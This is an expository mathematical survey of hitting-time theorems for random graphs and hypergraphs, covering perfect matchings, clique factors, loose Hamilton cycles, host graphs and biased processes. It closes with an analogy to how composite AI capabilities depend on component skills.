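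The exchange argument for graphs, which keeps the matching the same size, also fails. To cover a missed vertex v with a triple {v, a, b}, we usually have to remove two triples, one at a and one at b. The matching then has one fewer triple and misses four other vertices.

### From a threshold to the exact hyperedge

If isolated vertices are the only obstacle to a perfect matching, an average degree of about ln n should be enough. Early results needed far more. As Heckel and colleagues recount, Schmidt and Shamir proved that a perfect matching is likely once the average degree grows faster than √n. Frieze and Janson reduced this to n^(1/3), and Kim reduced it to n^(1/6) for hyperedges of three vertices.

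In *Factors in random graphs*, Johansson, Kahn and Vu (2008) proved that for each r there is a constant C such that a hypergraph with more than Cn ln n random hyperedges has a perfect matching with high probability, which is the right order of magnitude. Kahn (2019) showed that any C above 1/r is enough, which gives the sharp threshold. He also reduced the hitting-time theorem to a statement that he proved in *Hitting times for Shamir's Problem* (2020). By this theorem, the hyperedge that reaches the last isolated vertex also completes a perfect matching with high probability. After (n/r)(ln n + c) hyperedges, the probability of a perfect matching therefore tends to exp(−e^(−c)), as Cooper, Frieze, Molloy and Reed had conjectured in 1996.

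Kahn had long thought that the sharp constant might be within reach but that the hitting-time theorem was "probably hopeless". In retrospect, he considers the sharp constant the bigger step.

### Deleting hyperedges and counting matchings

The proof counts perfect matchings instead of looking for one. It starts from the complete hypergraph on n vertices, with r vertices in each hyperedge, which has n!/((n/r)!(r!)^(n/r)) perfect matchings. With 900 vertices and hyperedges of three vertices, this number has 1,422 digits. The proof then deletes hyperedges in random order until the required number remain, and shows that the number of perfect matchings stays close to what one would expect.

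A hyperedge's share is the fraction of the current perfect matchings that contain it. Deleting a hyperedge with share q multiplies the number of perfect matchings by 1 − q. Each perfect matching uses n/r hyperedges, so when m hyperedges remain, their average share is exactly (n/r)/m, regardless of which ones were deleted earlier. With n = 900 and r = 3, this average rises from about 2.5 in a million at the start to about 15 per cent when 2,040 hyperedges remain.

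When q is small, the deletion lowers the logarithm of the count by about q. If every deletion removed the average share, the number of perfect matchings would fall roughly in line with its expected value. The actual losses vary, and their differences from the average add up to a martingale, a running total whose expected next change is always zero. Such a total is unlikely to move far from zero if no single step can be large.

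The danger is that a few hyperedges carry most of the perfect matchings, since deleting one of them could destroy nearly all the matchings at once. Kahn therefore tracks two conditions:

1. The logarithm of the number of perfect matchings is within o(n) of its reference value.
2. No hyperedge has a share larger than a constant times the average.

If the second condition has held at every earlier stage, the martingale argument shows that the first almost certainly holds now. If the first holds now and the degrees are not too uneven, the second almost certainly holds now too. So neither condition is likely to be the first to fail. Kahn observes that most of the remaining probability of failure comes from uneven degrees, especially from vertices in too few hyperedges.

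### How entropy limits the shares

The hard part is deriving the second condition from the first. The proof uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a random choice is. A choice among d equally likely options has entropy ln d, and unequal probabilities make the entropy smaller. A uniformly random choice among a hypergraph's Φ perfect matchings therefore has entropy ln Φ.

We can reveal the chosen matching gradually by visiting the vertices in random order and asking which hyperedge covers each one. Suppose every vertex has degree about d, and a fraction x of the vertices are still uncovered when we reach an uncovered vertex v. A hyperedge at v is still possible only if its other r − 1 vertices are also uncovered, which is true of about x^(r−1) of the hyperedges at v. The choice at v therefore has entropy at most about ln d + (r − 1) ln x. Over the whole process, ln x averages −1, and there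 are n/r hyperedges to reveal. This gives

ln Φ ≤ (n/r)(ln d − (r − 1)) + o(n).

Under the first condition, ln Φ is at least this large, up to another error of o(n), so it nearly attains the upper bound. This is possible only if, at almost every vertex, nearly all the hyperedges are about equally likely to be in the random matching. Almost every hyperedge therefore has close to the average share.

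Johansson and colleagues had already combined random deletion, a martingale and entropy in 2008. Their entropy inequality lacked the term −(r − 1), so their upper bound was too high by an amount proportional to n. That allowed uneven shares, and they obtained the threshold only up to a constant factor.

A few hyperedges could still have enormous shares. To rule this out, Kahn assigns a weight to every set Z of r vertices, whether or not it is a hyperedge. The weight is the number of perfect matchings in the hypergraph after we remove the vertices of Z. If Z is a hyperedge, the weight is the number of perfect matchings that contain Z.

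The entropy argument shows that almost all hyperedges have typical weights. Kahn must then show the same for almost all sets of r vertices, including those that are not hyperedges. Suppose instead that a fixed fraction of the absent sets had atypical weights. Removing a small random batch of hyperedges, more than ln n but fewer than (ln n)², multiplies most weights by nearly the same factor, so it rarely changes whether a weight is typical. Almost every hyperedge in the batch therefore still has a typical weight.

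But we can generate the same situation in the opposite order, by first choosing the smaller hypergraph and then adding a uniformly random batch of absent sets. This batch would contain a fair proportion of the atypical sets, and the probability that it contains almost none is smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. Kahn calls this comparison the heart of the argument and says that its proof took longest to find.

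The last step bounds the largest weight. Starting from the heaviest set, we replace its vertices one at a time. For almost every choice of replacement, the new set has at least a constant fraction of the old set's weight. After r replacements we can reach almost any other set, so almost every set has a weight within a constant factor of the maximum. Since almost every set also has about the average weight, the maximum is at most a constant times the average.

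### Vertices in only a few hyperedges

At the hitting time, some vertices are in very few hyperedges, and at least one vertex is in only one hyperedge. That hyperedge has a share of 100 per cent, so the second condition fails. Kahn deals with the low-degree vertices first, much as the proof for graphs set aside the last isolated vertices and their partners. With high probability, we can choose a hyperedge at each low-degree vertex so that the chosen hyperedges are disjoint. Removing all their vertices leaves a hypergraph in which every vertex has degree at least a small constant times ln n. A perfect matching of this remainder, together with the chosen hyperedges, covers every vertex of the original hypergraph.

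The remainder is no longer an ordinary random hypergraph, because we know that none of its vertices has low degree. An ordinary random hypergraph of this size is very unlikely to satisfy this condition, so normally negligible events might no longer be negligible. The 2020 paper therefore chooses the final hypergraph first, subject to the degree condition, and recovers the earlier stages by putting the missing hyperedges back in random order. This makes the deletions not quite uniform, but Kahn shows that the expected loss at each step is at most slightly above the old average.

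### How many vertices the theorem needs

The proof also gives the number of perfect matchings at the hitting time. With high probability it is at least

(ln n / e^(r−1))^(n/r) × e^(−o(n)),

which is also the expected number up to a factor of the form e^(o(n)). This lower bound becomes large only when ln n exceeds e^(r−1). For triples, e² is about 7.39, while ln 900 is only 6.80.

At 900 vertices, therefore, 2,040 triples is a reasonable estimate of when the last isolated vertex disappears, but not of when a perfect matching appears. The expected number of perfect matchings is about 10^(−20) with 2,040 random triples and still only 0.0004 with 2,300, by which time the last isolated vertex has disappeared in about two-thirds of runs. The two hitting times therefore differ in at least about 65 per cent of runs.

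At (n/r) ln n hyperedges, the expected number of perfect matchings exceeds 1 only above about 2,650 vertices for hyperedges of three vertices, 900 million for hyperedges of four and 10^24 for hyperedges of five. With about a million vertices and 4.6 million triples, the expected number has some 85,000 digits. Small hypergraphs have too few possible matchings, even when every vertex is covered. This obstacle is global, so checking individual vertices does not reveal it.

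### From hyperedges to cliques

An r-clique is a set of r vertices that are all joined to one another, so a 3-clique is a triangle. A clique factor is a set of disjoint r-cliques that cover every vertex of a graph. The local obstacle to a clique factor is a vertex that lies in no r-clique. For triangles and a million vertices, the leading-order estimate is that the last such vertex joins a triangle at about 151 million edges, long after the last isolated vertex gains an edge.

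If we replace each r-clique of a graph with a hyperedge, a clique factor becomes a perfect matching. But cliques can share edges, so they don't appear independently, as hyperedges in a random hypergraph do. Riordan overcame this for cliques of four or more vertices, and Heckel for triangles, using a coupling, which generates two random objects together so that each has its usual distribution but the two are closely related.

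Burghart, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) describe Riordan's procedure in *The hitting time of nice factors*. Suppose each hyperedge should be present with probability π, slightly less than the probability that r given vertices form a clique in the random graph. We go through all sets of r vertices in turn:

1. Calculate the probability s that the set forms a clique, given everything revealed so far.
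2. If s is at least π, toss a coin that lands heads with probability π/s.
3. If it lands heads, check whether the clique is in the graph, and include the hyperedge exactly when it is.

The hyperedge is then present with probability s × π/s = π, and whenever it is present, so is the clique. If s is below π, we include the hyperedge with probability π without checking the clique. The coupling fails if we ever include one this way, but with high probability we never do. A perfect matching of the hypergraph therefore gives a clique factor of the graph, so Kahn's sharp threshold carries over to cliques.

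The hitting-time theorem is harder to carry over, because the coupling works in only one direction and the graph contains extra cliques with no corresponding hyperedge. Near the threshold for triangles, a graph with a million vertices has about 630,000 pairs of triangles that share an edge, while the hypergraph has only about 190 pairs of triples that share two vertices. One of the extra triangles could cover the last uncovered vertex of the graph while the corresponding vertex of the hypergraph was still isolated. The graph would then reach its hitting time too early for the hypergraph to supply a perfect matching. One new edge can also complete several cliques at once, whereas hyperedges arrive one at a time. Kahn saw "little chance" of deriving the hitting-time theorem for cliques from the one for hypergraphs.

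Heckel and colleagues proved that, with high probability, none of the extra cliques contains a vertex of low degree in the hypergraph. The extra cliques therefore cannot affect which vertices are the last to be covered. They then coupled the order in which edges and hyperedges arrive. A few hyperedges can still appear before their cliques do, but each of these shares two vertices with another hyperedge. Removing them, as part of a slightly larger random set, almost never changes when the last isolated vertex disappears. The remaining hypergraph is still a random hypergraph at its hitting time, and all its hyperedges correspond to cliques in the graph. So with high probability, a clique factor appears as soon as every vertex lies in an r-clique. *Graph factors and powers of Hamilton cycles in the budget-constrained random graph process* (2025) calls this the best current result on clique factors.

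### Other factors

For a fixed graph F, an F-factor is a set of disjoint copies of F that together cover every vertex. A vertex in no copy of F is the obvious local obstacle, but it is not always the last to disappear. Let F be a triangle with an extra edge joining it to a fourth vertex. An F-factor in a graph on n vertices needs n/4 disjoint triangles. But every vertex can lie in a copy of F when the graph has only n^(3/4) triangles, up to logarithmic factors, because most vertices can serve as the fourth vertex of some copy.

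Johansson and colleagues proposed a stronger condition, that every vertex lies in a copy of F and that enough vertices can fill each position in F. They conjectured that this condition has the same threshold as an F-factor, and suggested that the hitting times might also coincide. They proved the threshold conjecture when F is strictly balanced, which means that its number of edges divided by one less than its number of vertices is larger than the same ratio for any smaller part with at least two vertices. According to *Large-scale structures in random graphs* (2017), Gerke and McDowell later proved the threshold conjecture for another large class of graphs, leaving only some borderline cases open.

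Burghart and colleagues extended the hitting-time theorem from cliques to a class that Riordan had called nice graphs. A graph F is nice if:

- it is strictly balanced;
- it stays connected after the removal of any two vertices;
- adding one edge and deleting another never produces a copy of F.

Complete graphs on at least four vertices are nice, and so are complete bipartite graphs with at least three vertices on each side. The same r vertices can now hold several different copies of F, so Burghart and colleagues label each hyperedge with the copy it represents. Their theorem does not cover cycles of four or more vertices, which are strictly balanced, because removing two non-adjacent vertices disconnects them. As of 2024, even the sharp threshold remained open for strictly balanced graphs in general.

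### Loose Hamilton cycles

A loose Hamilton cycle in a hypergraph of triples is a cyclic sequence of triples that covers every vertex. Consecutive triples share exactly one vertex, and all other pairs of triples are disjoint. Half of the vertices are shared by two triples and the other half are private (in only one triple), so the number of vertices, n, must be even. With 900 vertices, the cycle has 450 triples.

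A Hamilton cycle in a graph uses two edges at every vertex, but a loose Hamilton cycle uses only one triple at some vertices. The local obstacle is therefore an isolated vertex, as for perfect matchings. León and Liu proved in *Hitting time for loose Hamilton cycles in the random hypergraph process* (2026) that, with high probability, the triple that covers the last isolated vertex also completes a loose Hamilton cycle. Kühn and Osthus had posed the problem. Tight Hamilton cycles, in which consecutive triples share two vertices, behave differently.

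Frieze and Pérez-Giménez had already found the sharp threshold, (n/3) ln n triples, by combining several disjoint perfect matchings into one hypergraph and finding a loose Hamilton cycle there. This method needs every vertex to be in at least two triples, but at the hitting time, one vertex has only just received its first. Any two perfect matchings would both have to use that triple, so they cannot be disjoint. A loose Hamilton cycle can still include the vertex as a private vertex, meaning one that is in only one of the cycle's triples.

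León and Liu therefore set aside every low-degree vertex before they look for the cycle. For each such vertex v, they choose a triple {v, a, b}, delete v and require the cycle to go directly from a to b. They call ab a prescribed pair. With high probability the chosen triples are disjoint, so the prescribed pairs do not interfere with one another. They then look for a cycle that covers the remaining vertices, uses every prescribed pair and otherwise consists of triples. Replacing each pair ab with its triple {v, a, b} restores v and gives a loose Hamilton cycle.

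To find this cycle, the proof adapts Kahn's method. It starts with all possible triples on the remaining vertices, deletes triples at random while keeping the prescribed pairs, and counts the cycles that survive. Kahn's entropy inequality applies only to perfect matchings, so the proof turns each cycle into one by choosing a direction around it and splitting every shared vertex into an incoming and an outgoing copy. It leaves out the copies next to prescribed pairs, and each remaining copy lies in exactly one triple.

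Kahn's method of replacing vertices one at a time also has to change, because it could break a cycle into several smaller ones. León and Liu instead shorten and rebuild small segments of the cycle, which keeps it in one piece.

Their method also gives the number of loose Hamilton cycles at the hitting time, which for triples is (2(ln n)/e²)^(n/2) up to a factor of e^(o(n)). With 900 vertices and 2,040 triples, the expected number of loose Hamilton cycles is about 10^95, compared with 10^(−20) for perfect matchings. At this size, the expected number therefore rules out the coincidence in most runs for perfect matchings but not for loose Hamilton cycles, although a large expected number does not prove that a cycle is likely to exist.

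The same approach works for graphs, where it proves the hitting-time theorem for Hamilton cycles without Pósa's rotations.

### The machine-checked proof

León and Liu's paper proves the theorem in detail for triples. When hyperedges have r vertices, each hyperedge of the cycle has r − 2 private vertices, and n must be a multiple of r − 1. Forming a prescribed pair now requires deleting a whole block of private vertices that includes the low-degree vertex. The low-degree vertices must also be farther apart so that these blocks do not interfere.

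León and Liu report that a large language model helped develop this extension "semi-automatically" and then formalised it automatically in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They thank Wanfang Chen for exploring the extension with GPT. Work on the Lean version exposed gaps in the proposed argument, which they repaired with GPT's help. For the paper as a whole, they report using GPT 6 Pro to discuss proof strategies, check and formalise proofs, and improve the writing.

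The Lean proof covers the hitting-time theorem for every fixed r of at least 3, including triples. León registered it in October 2026 with Palomar, a registry of formal proofs. Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate*, a model for submissions, puts the theorem's statement in a short file separate from the full proof, and a program checks that the two match. Readers who trust Lean then need only check that the short statement, with its definitions of the random process and the loose Hamilton cycle, expresses the intended theorem.

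## Checking whether the coincidence holds in another setting

The classical theorems concern edges that arrive in uniformly random order, with every pair of vertices available. If some pairs are never joined, or some edges tend to come early, the two hitting times can separate. The proofs suggest four things to check in a new setting:

1. The local condition is necessary. Whatever the order of arrival, the global property cannot appear while a single vertex, or another small piece, still violates the condition.
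2. The last violations are few and far apart, so each one disappears separately, through an edge that leads into the rest of the structure.
3. The rest of the structure expands. No larger set of vertices is as easy to cut off, or to deprive of neighbours, as a single vertex.
4. Edges arrive in close to uniformly random order, at least while the last violations are disappearing.

A setting that passes these checks is a good candidate for a hitting-time theorem, but proving one still requires determining how few and how far apart the violations must be, and how much expansion is enough, all of which depend on the property.

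### Host graphs with weak links

The host graph is the fixed graph from which the process draws its edges, and in the standard process it is the complete graph. Gacitúa Fuentes and colleagues give two cliques joined by one edge as a simple host for which the coincidence fails. Suppose each clique has 500 vertices. The host then has 249,501 edges, and the last isolated vertex disappears after about 3,700 of them have arrived, on average. The joining edge is equally likely to arrive at any point, so it is present by then in only about 1.5 per cent of runs. In the other runs, the graph has no isolated vertex but stays disconnected, on average until half of the host's edges have arrived.

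Even with 10 joining edges, attached to different vertices, the cliques are still separate in about 86 per cent of runs when the last isolated vertex disappears. This falls to about 23 per cent with 100 joining edges, and to 0.1 per cent with 500, where every vertex has one edge to the other clique.

The same calculation works for other obstacles. Suppose an obstacle could occur in M places, and each occurrence requires b particular edges to be missing. When a fraction p of the host's edges has arrived, the expected number of such obstacles is about M(1 − p)^b. If the host has n vertices, each of degree d, the expected number of isolated vertices is about n(1 − p)^d. The coincidence may fail whenever another kind of obstacle is still common when this number falls to 1.

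Diskin and Geisler use this to build a host graph that looks well connected but still fails. It is d-regular (every vertex has degree d) and consists of hubs and clusters. The hubs form a random-like regular graph among themselves. Each hub has its own cluster of d + 1 vertices, nearly all joined to one another. The only edges leaving a cluster are the 9d/19 that join it to its hub.

For d = 190 and 5,208 hubs, the host has about a million vertices. Each hub has 100 edges to other hubs and 90 to its cluster. Isolating a vertex takes 190 missing edges, but detaching a whole cluster of 191 vertices takes only 90. When 7.0 per cent of the host's edges have arrived, the expected number of isolated vertices is 1, while the expected number of detached clusters is about 7.5. The expected number of detached clusters falls to 1 only when 9.1 per cent of the edges have arrived. Diskin and Geisler prove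 that such hosts exist whenever d grows with n, but no faster than √n. With high probability, the last isolated vertex then disappears before the graph becomes connected, and even the thresholds for these two events differ by a constant factor.

### How much expansion is enough for connectivity

In the host made of hubs and clusters, every set of up to half the vertices has at least one outgoing edge for every ten vertices in the set. If a set is much smaller than d, nearly all its edges also leave the set. The clusters are slightly too large for this second property to apply to them.

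Diskin and Geisler's positive theorem extends the guarantee to larger sets. Their host is d-regular, where d tends to infinity but is at most n^(1−a) for some constant a > 0. It must satisfy two conditions:

- Every set of s ≤ n/2 vertices has at least cs outgoing edges, for some constant c > 0.
- Every set of s ≤ Cd ln n vertices has at least (1 − ε)ds outgoing edges, where ε is a small constant and C is a large one that depends on c and k.

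Then, for every fixed k, with high probability, the edge that raises the minimum degree to k also makes the graph k-connected. The second condition is demanding, because a set of s vertices can have at most ds outgoing edges. In the example, a cluster of 191 vertices has 90 outgoing edges out of a maximum of 36,290. Diskin and Geisler leave open whether the factor ln n is needed.

The theorem covers random regular graphs of growing degree and the hypercube. The vertices of the 20-dimensional hypercube are the 1,048,576 strings of 20 zeros and ones, and an edge joins two strings that differ in one place. If each edge is present with probability p = 1/2, a vertex is isolated with probability 2^(−20), so the expected number of isolated vertices is exactly 1. The graph therefore becomes connected when roughly half of the hypercube's 10.5 million edges have been added.

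The proof first shows that, shortly before the minimum degree reaches k, no two vertices of degree below k are neighbours in the host. Ignoring powers of ln n, a given host edge has both ends of such low degree with probability about 1/n², and the host has only dn/2 edges, so the expected number of such edges is about d/n. This is why d has to stay below n^(1−a). When the host is the complete graph, all the low-degree vertices are neighbours in it, so the classical proof has to show instead that the edges between them do not arrive too soon.

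The next step rules out components of between 2 and Cd ln n vertices, even after the deletion of any k vertices. It counts trees as in the connectivity proof, but in a d-regular host at most (ed)^(s−1) trees with s vertices include a given vertex, far fewer than in the complete graph. The condition on smaller sets ensures that cutting off such a tree requires nearly ds missing edges. For larger components, Diskin and Geisler hold back about n/2 randomly chosen edges and add them at the end of this step. The condition on sets of up to half the vertices ensures that there are enough host edges between any two groups of large components for the late edges to join them.

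### Hamilton cycles in pseudorandom host graphs

Hamilton cycles require stronger conditions on the host graph than connectivity does. Chen and colleagues measure expansion through the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for each vertex, with a 1 where an edge joins the two vertices and a 0 elsewhere. For a d-regular graph on n vertices, the largest eigenvalue is d. Let λ be the largest absolute value among the others. By the expander mixing lemma, the number of edges between two disjoint sets of k and l vertices differs from dkl/n by at most λ√(kl). A random graph of the same density would have about dkl/n such edges, so if λ is small compared with d, the host's edges are spread almost as evenly as random ones, and the host is called pseudorandom. Two cliques joined by one edge are far from pseudorandom, since their second eigenvalue is almost as large as the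 first.

Chen and colleagues prove that there is a constant C such that, if d/λ is at least C, the edge that raises the minimum degree to 2 also completes a Hamilton cycle with high probability. Frieze and Krivelevich began this line of work in 2002 with a theorem that required d to be at least of order (n ln n)^(3/4), and they asked how far the condition on λ could be weakened. In the new theorem, d can be any sufficiently large constant.

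The proof first shows that the graph at the hitting time has at most n^0.11 vertices of low degree, that any two of them are more than four edges apart, and that the rest of the graph is a strong expander. It then deletes the low-degree vertices and represents each one by one of the artificial edges. The new ingredient is a theorem that any strong enough expander has a Hamilton cycle through up to n^0.12 prescribed edges, provided that any two of them are at least three edges apart. The theorem's proof uses Pósa's rotations and ensures that no rotation removes a prescribed edge.

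The theorem is valuable because it shows that the condition d/λ ≥ C does not have to become stricter as the host grows. It does not cover graphs of any practical size, however. The proof takes C = e^(10^21), and since λ is never less than 1, the host's degree d would have to be at least that large.

The hitting time can be very late in a sparse host. In a host with a million vertices, each of degree 10, the expected number of vertices with fewer than two edges falls to 1 only when about 83 per cent of the host's edges have arrived. In the complete graph on a million vertices, it falls to 1 when less than 0.002 per cent of the edges have arrived.

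For dense hosts, a condition on degrees can replace the one on eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues recount that Johansson proved the coincidence for hosts in which every vertex has degree at least βn, for any constant β above 1/2. The two cliques are a counterexample for any constant below 1/2, because each of their vertices is joined to almost half of the others.

### Host graphs in which some vertices are worse connected than others

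All vertices in a regular host have the same degree. Gacitúa Fuentes and colleagues drop this assumption by drawing the host from a graphon, a symmetric function W that assigns a probability to every pair of numbers between 0 and 1. Each vertex gets a uniformly random type between 0 and 1, and the host has an edge between vertices of types x and y with probability W(x,y). The process then reveals the host's edges in uniformly random order.

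The degree of type x is the average of W(x,y) over all y, and a vertex of type x has about n times this number of neighbours in the host. Let g(t) be the share of types with degree at most t. Suppose that g(t)/t tends to 0 as t tends to 0, and that the types do not split into two groups with no edges between them. Then, with high probability, the edge that reaches the last isolated vertex also makes the graph connected.

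Two examples show what the condition on g excludes and what it allows. If W(x,y) = xy, type x has degree x/2, so g(t) = 2t and the condition fails. The expected number of isolated vertices in the host then tends to 2, and by another theorem in the paper, the probability that there are none tends to e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent. In the other 86.5 per cent of cases, the host has an isolated vertex, so the process never reaches either hitting time. If instead W(x,y) = √(xy), type x has degree (2/3)√x, so g(t) = 9t²/4 for small t. The condition then holds, although some types still have degrees arbitrarily close to zero.

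The second example also shows that the coincidence can hold without a sharp threshold. Once a fraction q of the host's edges have been added, the expected number of isolated vertices is about 4.5/(q²n). This number falls as a power of q, whereas in the standard process it falls exponentially. With a million vertices, the probability that no isolated vertex remains rises from 5 per cent at about 270 million edges to 95 per cent at about 2.1 billion. That rise takes a nearly eightfold increase in edges, however large n is. Yet in almost every run, the graph still becomes connected exactly when the last isolated vertex gains its first edge.

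When the degrees of the types are bounded away from zero, the common hitting time is much closer to that of the standard process. If the average degree is D and the lowest is δ, it is close to (D/δ)(n/2) ln n. If the lowest degree is half the average, the graph needs about twice as many edges as in the standard process, even if very few vertices have that degree, as long as their share does not shrink with n.

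The proof relies on averages of e^(−qn·degree) over all types, which give the expected number of isolated vertices at each stage. It requires no expansion condition beyond the connectedness of W. This is plausible because a host drawn from a graphon has a number of edges proportional to n², and many of them cross any fixed division of the types into two groups.

### A property that has to wait for something else

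A tight Hamilton cycle in a hypergraph of triples arranges all the vertices in a circle so that every three consecutive vertices form a triple. Each vertex is then in three of the cycle's triples, so a vertex in fewer than three triples is a local obstacle. But every vertex is in at least three triples long before the cycle can exist.

The n vertices can be arranged in a circle in (n − 1)!/2 ways, and an arrangement forms a tight Hamilton cycle if n particular triples are all present. If each triple is present independently with probability p, the expected number of tight Hamilton cycles is (n − 1)!·p^n/2, which is roughly (np/e)^n. When p is below e/n by any fixed factor, this tends to zero, so with high probability no tight Hamilton cycle exists. Narayanan and Schacht proved in 2020 that e/n is the sharp threshold.

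With 900 vertices, p = e/n gives about 366,000 triples, whereas the last isolated vertex disappears after about 2,040. When the cycle appears, each vertex is in about 1,220 triples on average. The hypergraph reaches every fixed minimum degree far earlier, so no such degree coincides with the cycle's appearance. The obstacle is that too few of the possible arrangements have all their triples, which is a property of the whole hypergraph.

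A loose Hamilton cycle needs only half as many triples as there are vertices, which allows far more arrangements per triple. That is why isolated vertices are the last obstacle to loose cycles but not to tight ones. A quick test in any new setting is to compute the expected number of copies of the desired structure at the moment the last local obstacle disappears. If that number is still near zero, the coincidence fails.

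### When the process favours some edges

We can also keep the host graph and the property the same but change the order in which edges arrive. In the min-degree process, which Wormald introduced, each step picks a random vertex among those of lowest degree and joins it to a random vertex that is not yet its neighbour. This targets the local obstacle directly, so isolated vertices disappear after only about n ln 2 edges. For a million vertices, this is about 693,000 edges, a tenth of the number needed when edges arrive in uniformly random order.

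The graph cannot be connected at that point, because connecting a million vertices takes at least 999,999 edges. The remaining weak points are also not few and far apart, since about 69 per cent of all vertices have exactly one edge when the last isolated vertex gets its first.

Gao and Koerts (2023), in *On the pre- and post-positional semi-random graph processes*, cite a result by Kang, Koh, Ree and Łuczak that the graph is connected with high probability only from minimum degree 3, at about 1.73n edges. Amir and Lubetzky, in *On two biased graph processes*, summarise a closely related result in the same way. Minimum degree 2 arrives earlier, after about 1.22n edges, which would be enough to connect the graph if they were well placed.

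A rough count explains why minimum degree 3 matters. The graph has only a constant times n edges, so three given vertices form a triangle with probability of order 1/n³, and there are about n³/6 ways to choose them. While many vertices have degree 2, a triangle has a fair chance of having no other edges, so the expected number of detached triangles does not tend to zero. Once every vertex has degree at least 3, a detached piece with s vertices needs at least 3s/2 edges, and the expected number of such pieces is of order n^(−s/2) for each fixed s. In the standard process at the connectivity threshold, the average degree is about ln n, so the vertices of a detached triangle would need far fewer edges than usual.

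Gao and Koerts also study a game in which one end of each new edge is random and a player chooses the other. A player who always joins different components can connect an n-vertex graph in n − 1 rounds. Making it 2-connected takes about 1.22n rounds, the same to leading order as reaching minimum degree 2. The two times need not coincide exactly. Gao and Koerts's strategy first reaches minimum degree 2 and then takes further rounds to join the pieces, though these are negligible in number compared with n.

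Amir and Lubetzky study milder biases, which show when a departure from uniform order matters. In one of their processes, each step adds a missing edge with probability proportional to its weight, which is K if neither endpoint is isolated and 1 otherwise. Setting K = 1 gives the standard process. They prove that for every K > 0, the connectivity threshold is max(1/2, K) times the usual (n/2) ln n.

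Near the end, almost all missing edges have weight K, so each new edge touches a given isolated vertex with probability about 2/(Kn) instead of 2/n. Isolated vertices therefore last K times as long as usual. With K = 2, connectivity takes twice as many edges. With K = 1/4, isolated vertices disappear after a quarter of the usual number of edges, but connectivity takes half the usual number because isolated edges remain. Both ends of an isolated edge already have a neighbour, so the bias does not speed up its disappearance, and isolated edges disappear at their usual time, (n/4) ln n. They become the last obstacle when K falls below about 1/2.

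In the other process, an edge between two isolated vertices has weight 1 and every other edge has weight K. The connectivity threshold is the usual one for every K > 0. Near this threshold, only a few isolated vertices remain and hardly any missing edge joins two of them, so nearly all the missing edges have the same weight. The edges can therefore arrive in a far from uniform order at the start without changing when the graph becomes connected.

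### Obstacles other than a vertex of low degree

The local obstacle can also be a row of a matrix, a pair of vertices or a vertex that an opponent can attack.

An n × n matrix starts with all zeros, and randomly chosen zeros are changed to ones, one at a time. The matrix is not invertible while it has a zero row or column. Addario-Berry and Eslava proved in 2014 that, with high probability, it first becomes invertible when the last zero row or column disappears. If rows and columns are the two sides of a bipartite graph and ones are its edges, zero rows and columns are isolated vertices. An invertible matrix gives a graph with a perfect matching, because each nonzero term in its determinant corresponds to a perfect matching. The converse fails because these terms can cancel.

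Invertibility is not monotone. If the entries of a 2 × 2 zero matrix are changed to 1 one at a time, then whatever the order, the matrix first becomes invertible exactly when it first has no zero row or column. But changing the fourth entry makes the two rows equal, so the matrix is no longer invertible. The theorem therefore concerns the first time the matrix is invertible, and the matrix may later lose that property.

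In hypergraphs, the obstacle can be a set of vertices that no hyperedge contains. Cooley, Kang and Koch (2016), in *Threshold and hitting time for high-order connectedness in random hypergraphs*, fix a number j smaller than the size of the hyperedges. They call a hypergraph j-connected if a sequence of hyperedges, each sharing at least j vertices with the next, links any two sets of j vertices. With high probability, the random hypergraph becomes j-connected as soon as every set of j vertices is inside some hyperedge. Poole had already proved the case j = 1, where the obstacle is an isolated vertex.

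For triples and j = 2, every pair of vertices must be in a triple, which happens near p = 2(ln n)/n. With 900 vertices, that is about 1.8 million triples, nearly 900 times as many as it takes to cover every vertex. It is about five times as many as it takes for a tight Hamilton cycle to appear, since such a cycle can exist while some pairs are in no triple. The main difficulty in the proof is that a large component could contain very few of the pairs at some vertices. Cooley, Kang and Koch handle this by finding part of one component that is spread evenly over all the vertices, and showing that every other component with more than one set joins it.

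In random complexes, the absence of holes takes the place of connectedness. In the simplest version, all n vertices and all edges are present, and filled triangles are added at random. A set of triangles fills a loop if the loop consists of exactly the edges that lie in an odd number of those triangles. An edge in no triangle is a local obstacle, because no set of triangles fills a loop through it. Linial and Meshulam found that every loop can be filled once each triangle is present with probability above about 2(ln n)/n, and Kahle and Pittel linked this threshold to the disappearance of the last edge in no triangle.

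In *Phase transition in cohomology groups of non-uniform random simplicial complexes*, Cooley, Del Giudice and colleagues (2020) build a random complex from pieces of several dimensions, each arriving with all its edges and faces. A new edge can now close an unfilled loop, so the complex could in principle lose the property and regain it several times. They prove that, under suitable conditions on the arrival rates, the complex with high probability lacks the property until the last of its smallest obstructions disappears and has it from then on.

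In a Maker-Breaker game, two players take turns claiming the edges of a graph. Breaker starts, and Maker wins if Maker's edges have the desired property. If a vertex has at most 2k − 1 edges, Breaker can hold Maker to at most k − 1 of them. Maker can therefore build a graph with minimum degree k only if the original graph has minimum degree at least 2k. *Hitting time results for Maker-Breaker games* proves that this degree condition is also enough in the random graph process. With high probability, Maker can first force k-connectivity when the minimum degree reaches 2k, a perfect matching when it reaches 2 (for even n), and a Hamilton cycle when it reaches 4.

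While the minimum degree is 2 or 3, the graph typically has a Hamilton cycle, but Breaker can prevent Maker from building one. With a million vertices, about 2.3 million edges are added during this stage. The last obstacle therefore depends on whether the cycle only has to exist or Maker has to build it against Breaker, but in both cases we can tell from the minimum degree when that obstacle has gone.

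## Stating the AI analogy precisely: a capability that needs every skill

To answer a question in Spanish about a chart, an AI system has to understand Spanish, read the chart and reason about the numbers. These abilities are component skills, and answering such questions is a composite capability. By analogy with the hitting-time theorems, one might expect the composite capability to appear abruptly, when the system acquires the last skill it lacked.

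Suppose a capability needs n skills. Let T_i be the time at which the system acquires skill i, and T the time at which it acquires the capability. Time could mean training steps or the amount of training data. If the system never loses a skill, then

T ≥ max(T₁, …, Tₙ),

because the capability needs every skill, including the last. The analogy claims that the two sides are equal.

In the random graph process, T_i is the number of edges present when vertex i gains its first edge. So max T_i is the hitting time for having no isolated vertices, and T is the hitting time for connectivity. The inequality T ≥ max T_i is immediate for graphs, and also for skills if the capability requires all of them. It can fail if a system has memorised the answers, because the system can then succeed before it has the skills. The connectivity theorem proves that T = max T_i for nearly all shuffles of the edges,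 but equality for skills needs a separate argument.

### A definition in place of a theorem

The simplest model of a composite capability defines it as having all n skills. The capability's arrival time T then equals the largest skill arrival time T_i in every run, for every n and whatever order the skills arrive in. The connectivity theorem would also be true by definition if "connected" meant "having no isolated vertices". The actual theorem needs a proof because it compares two properties with separate definitions.

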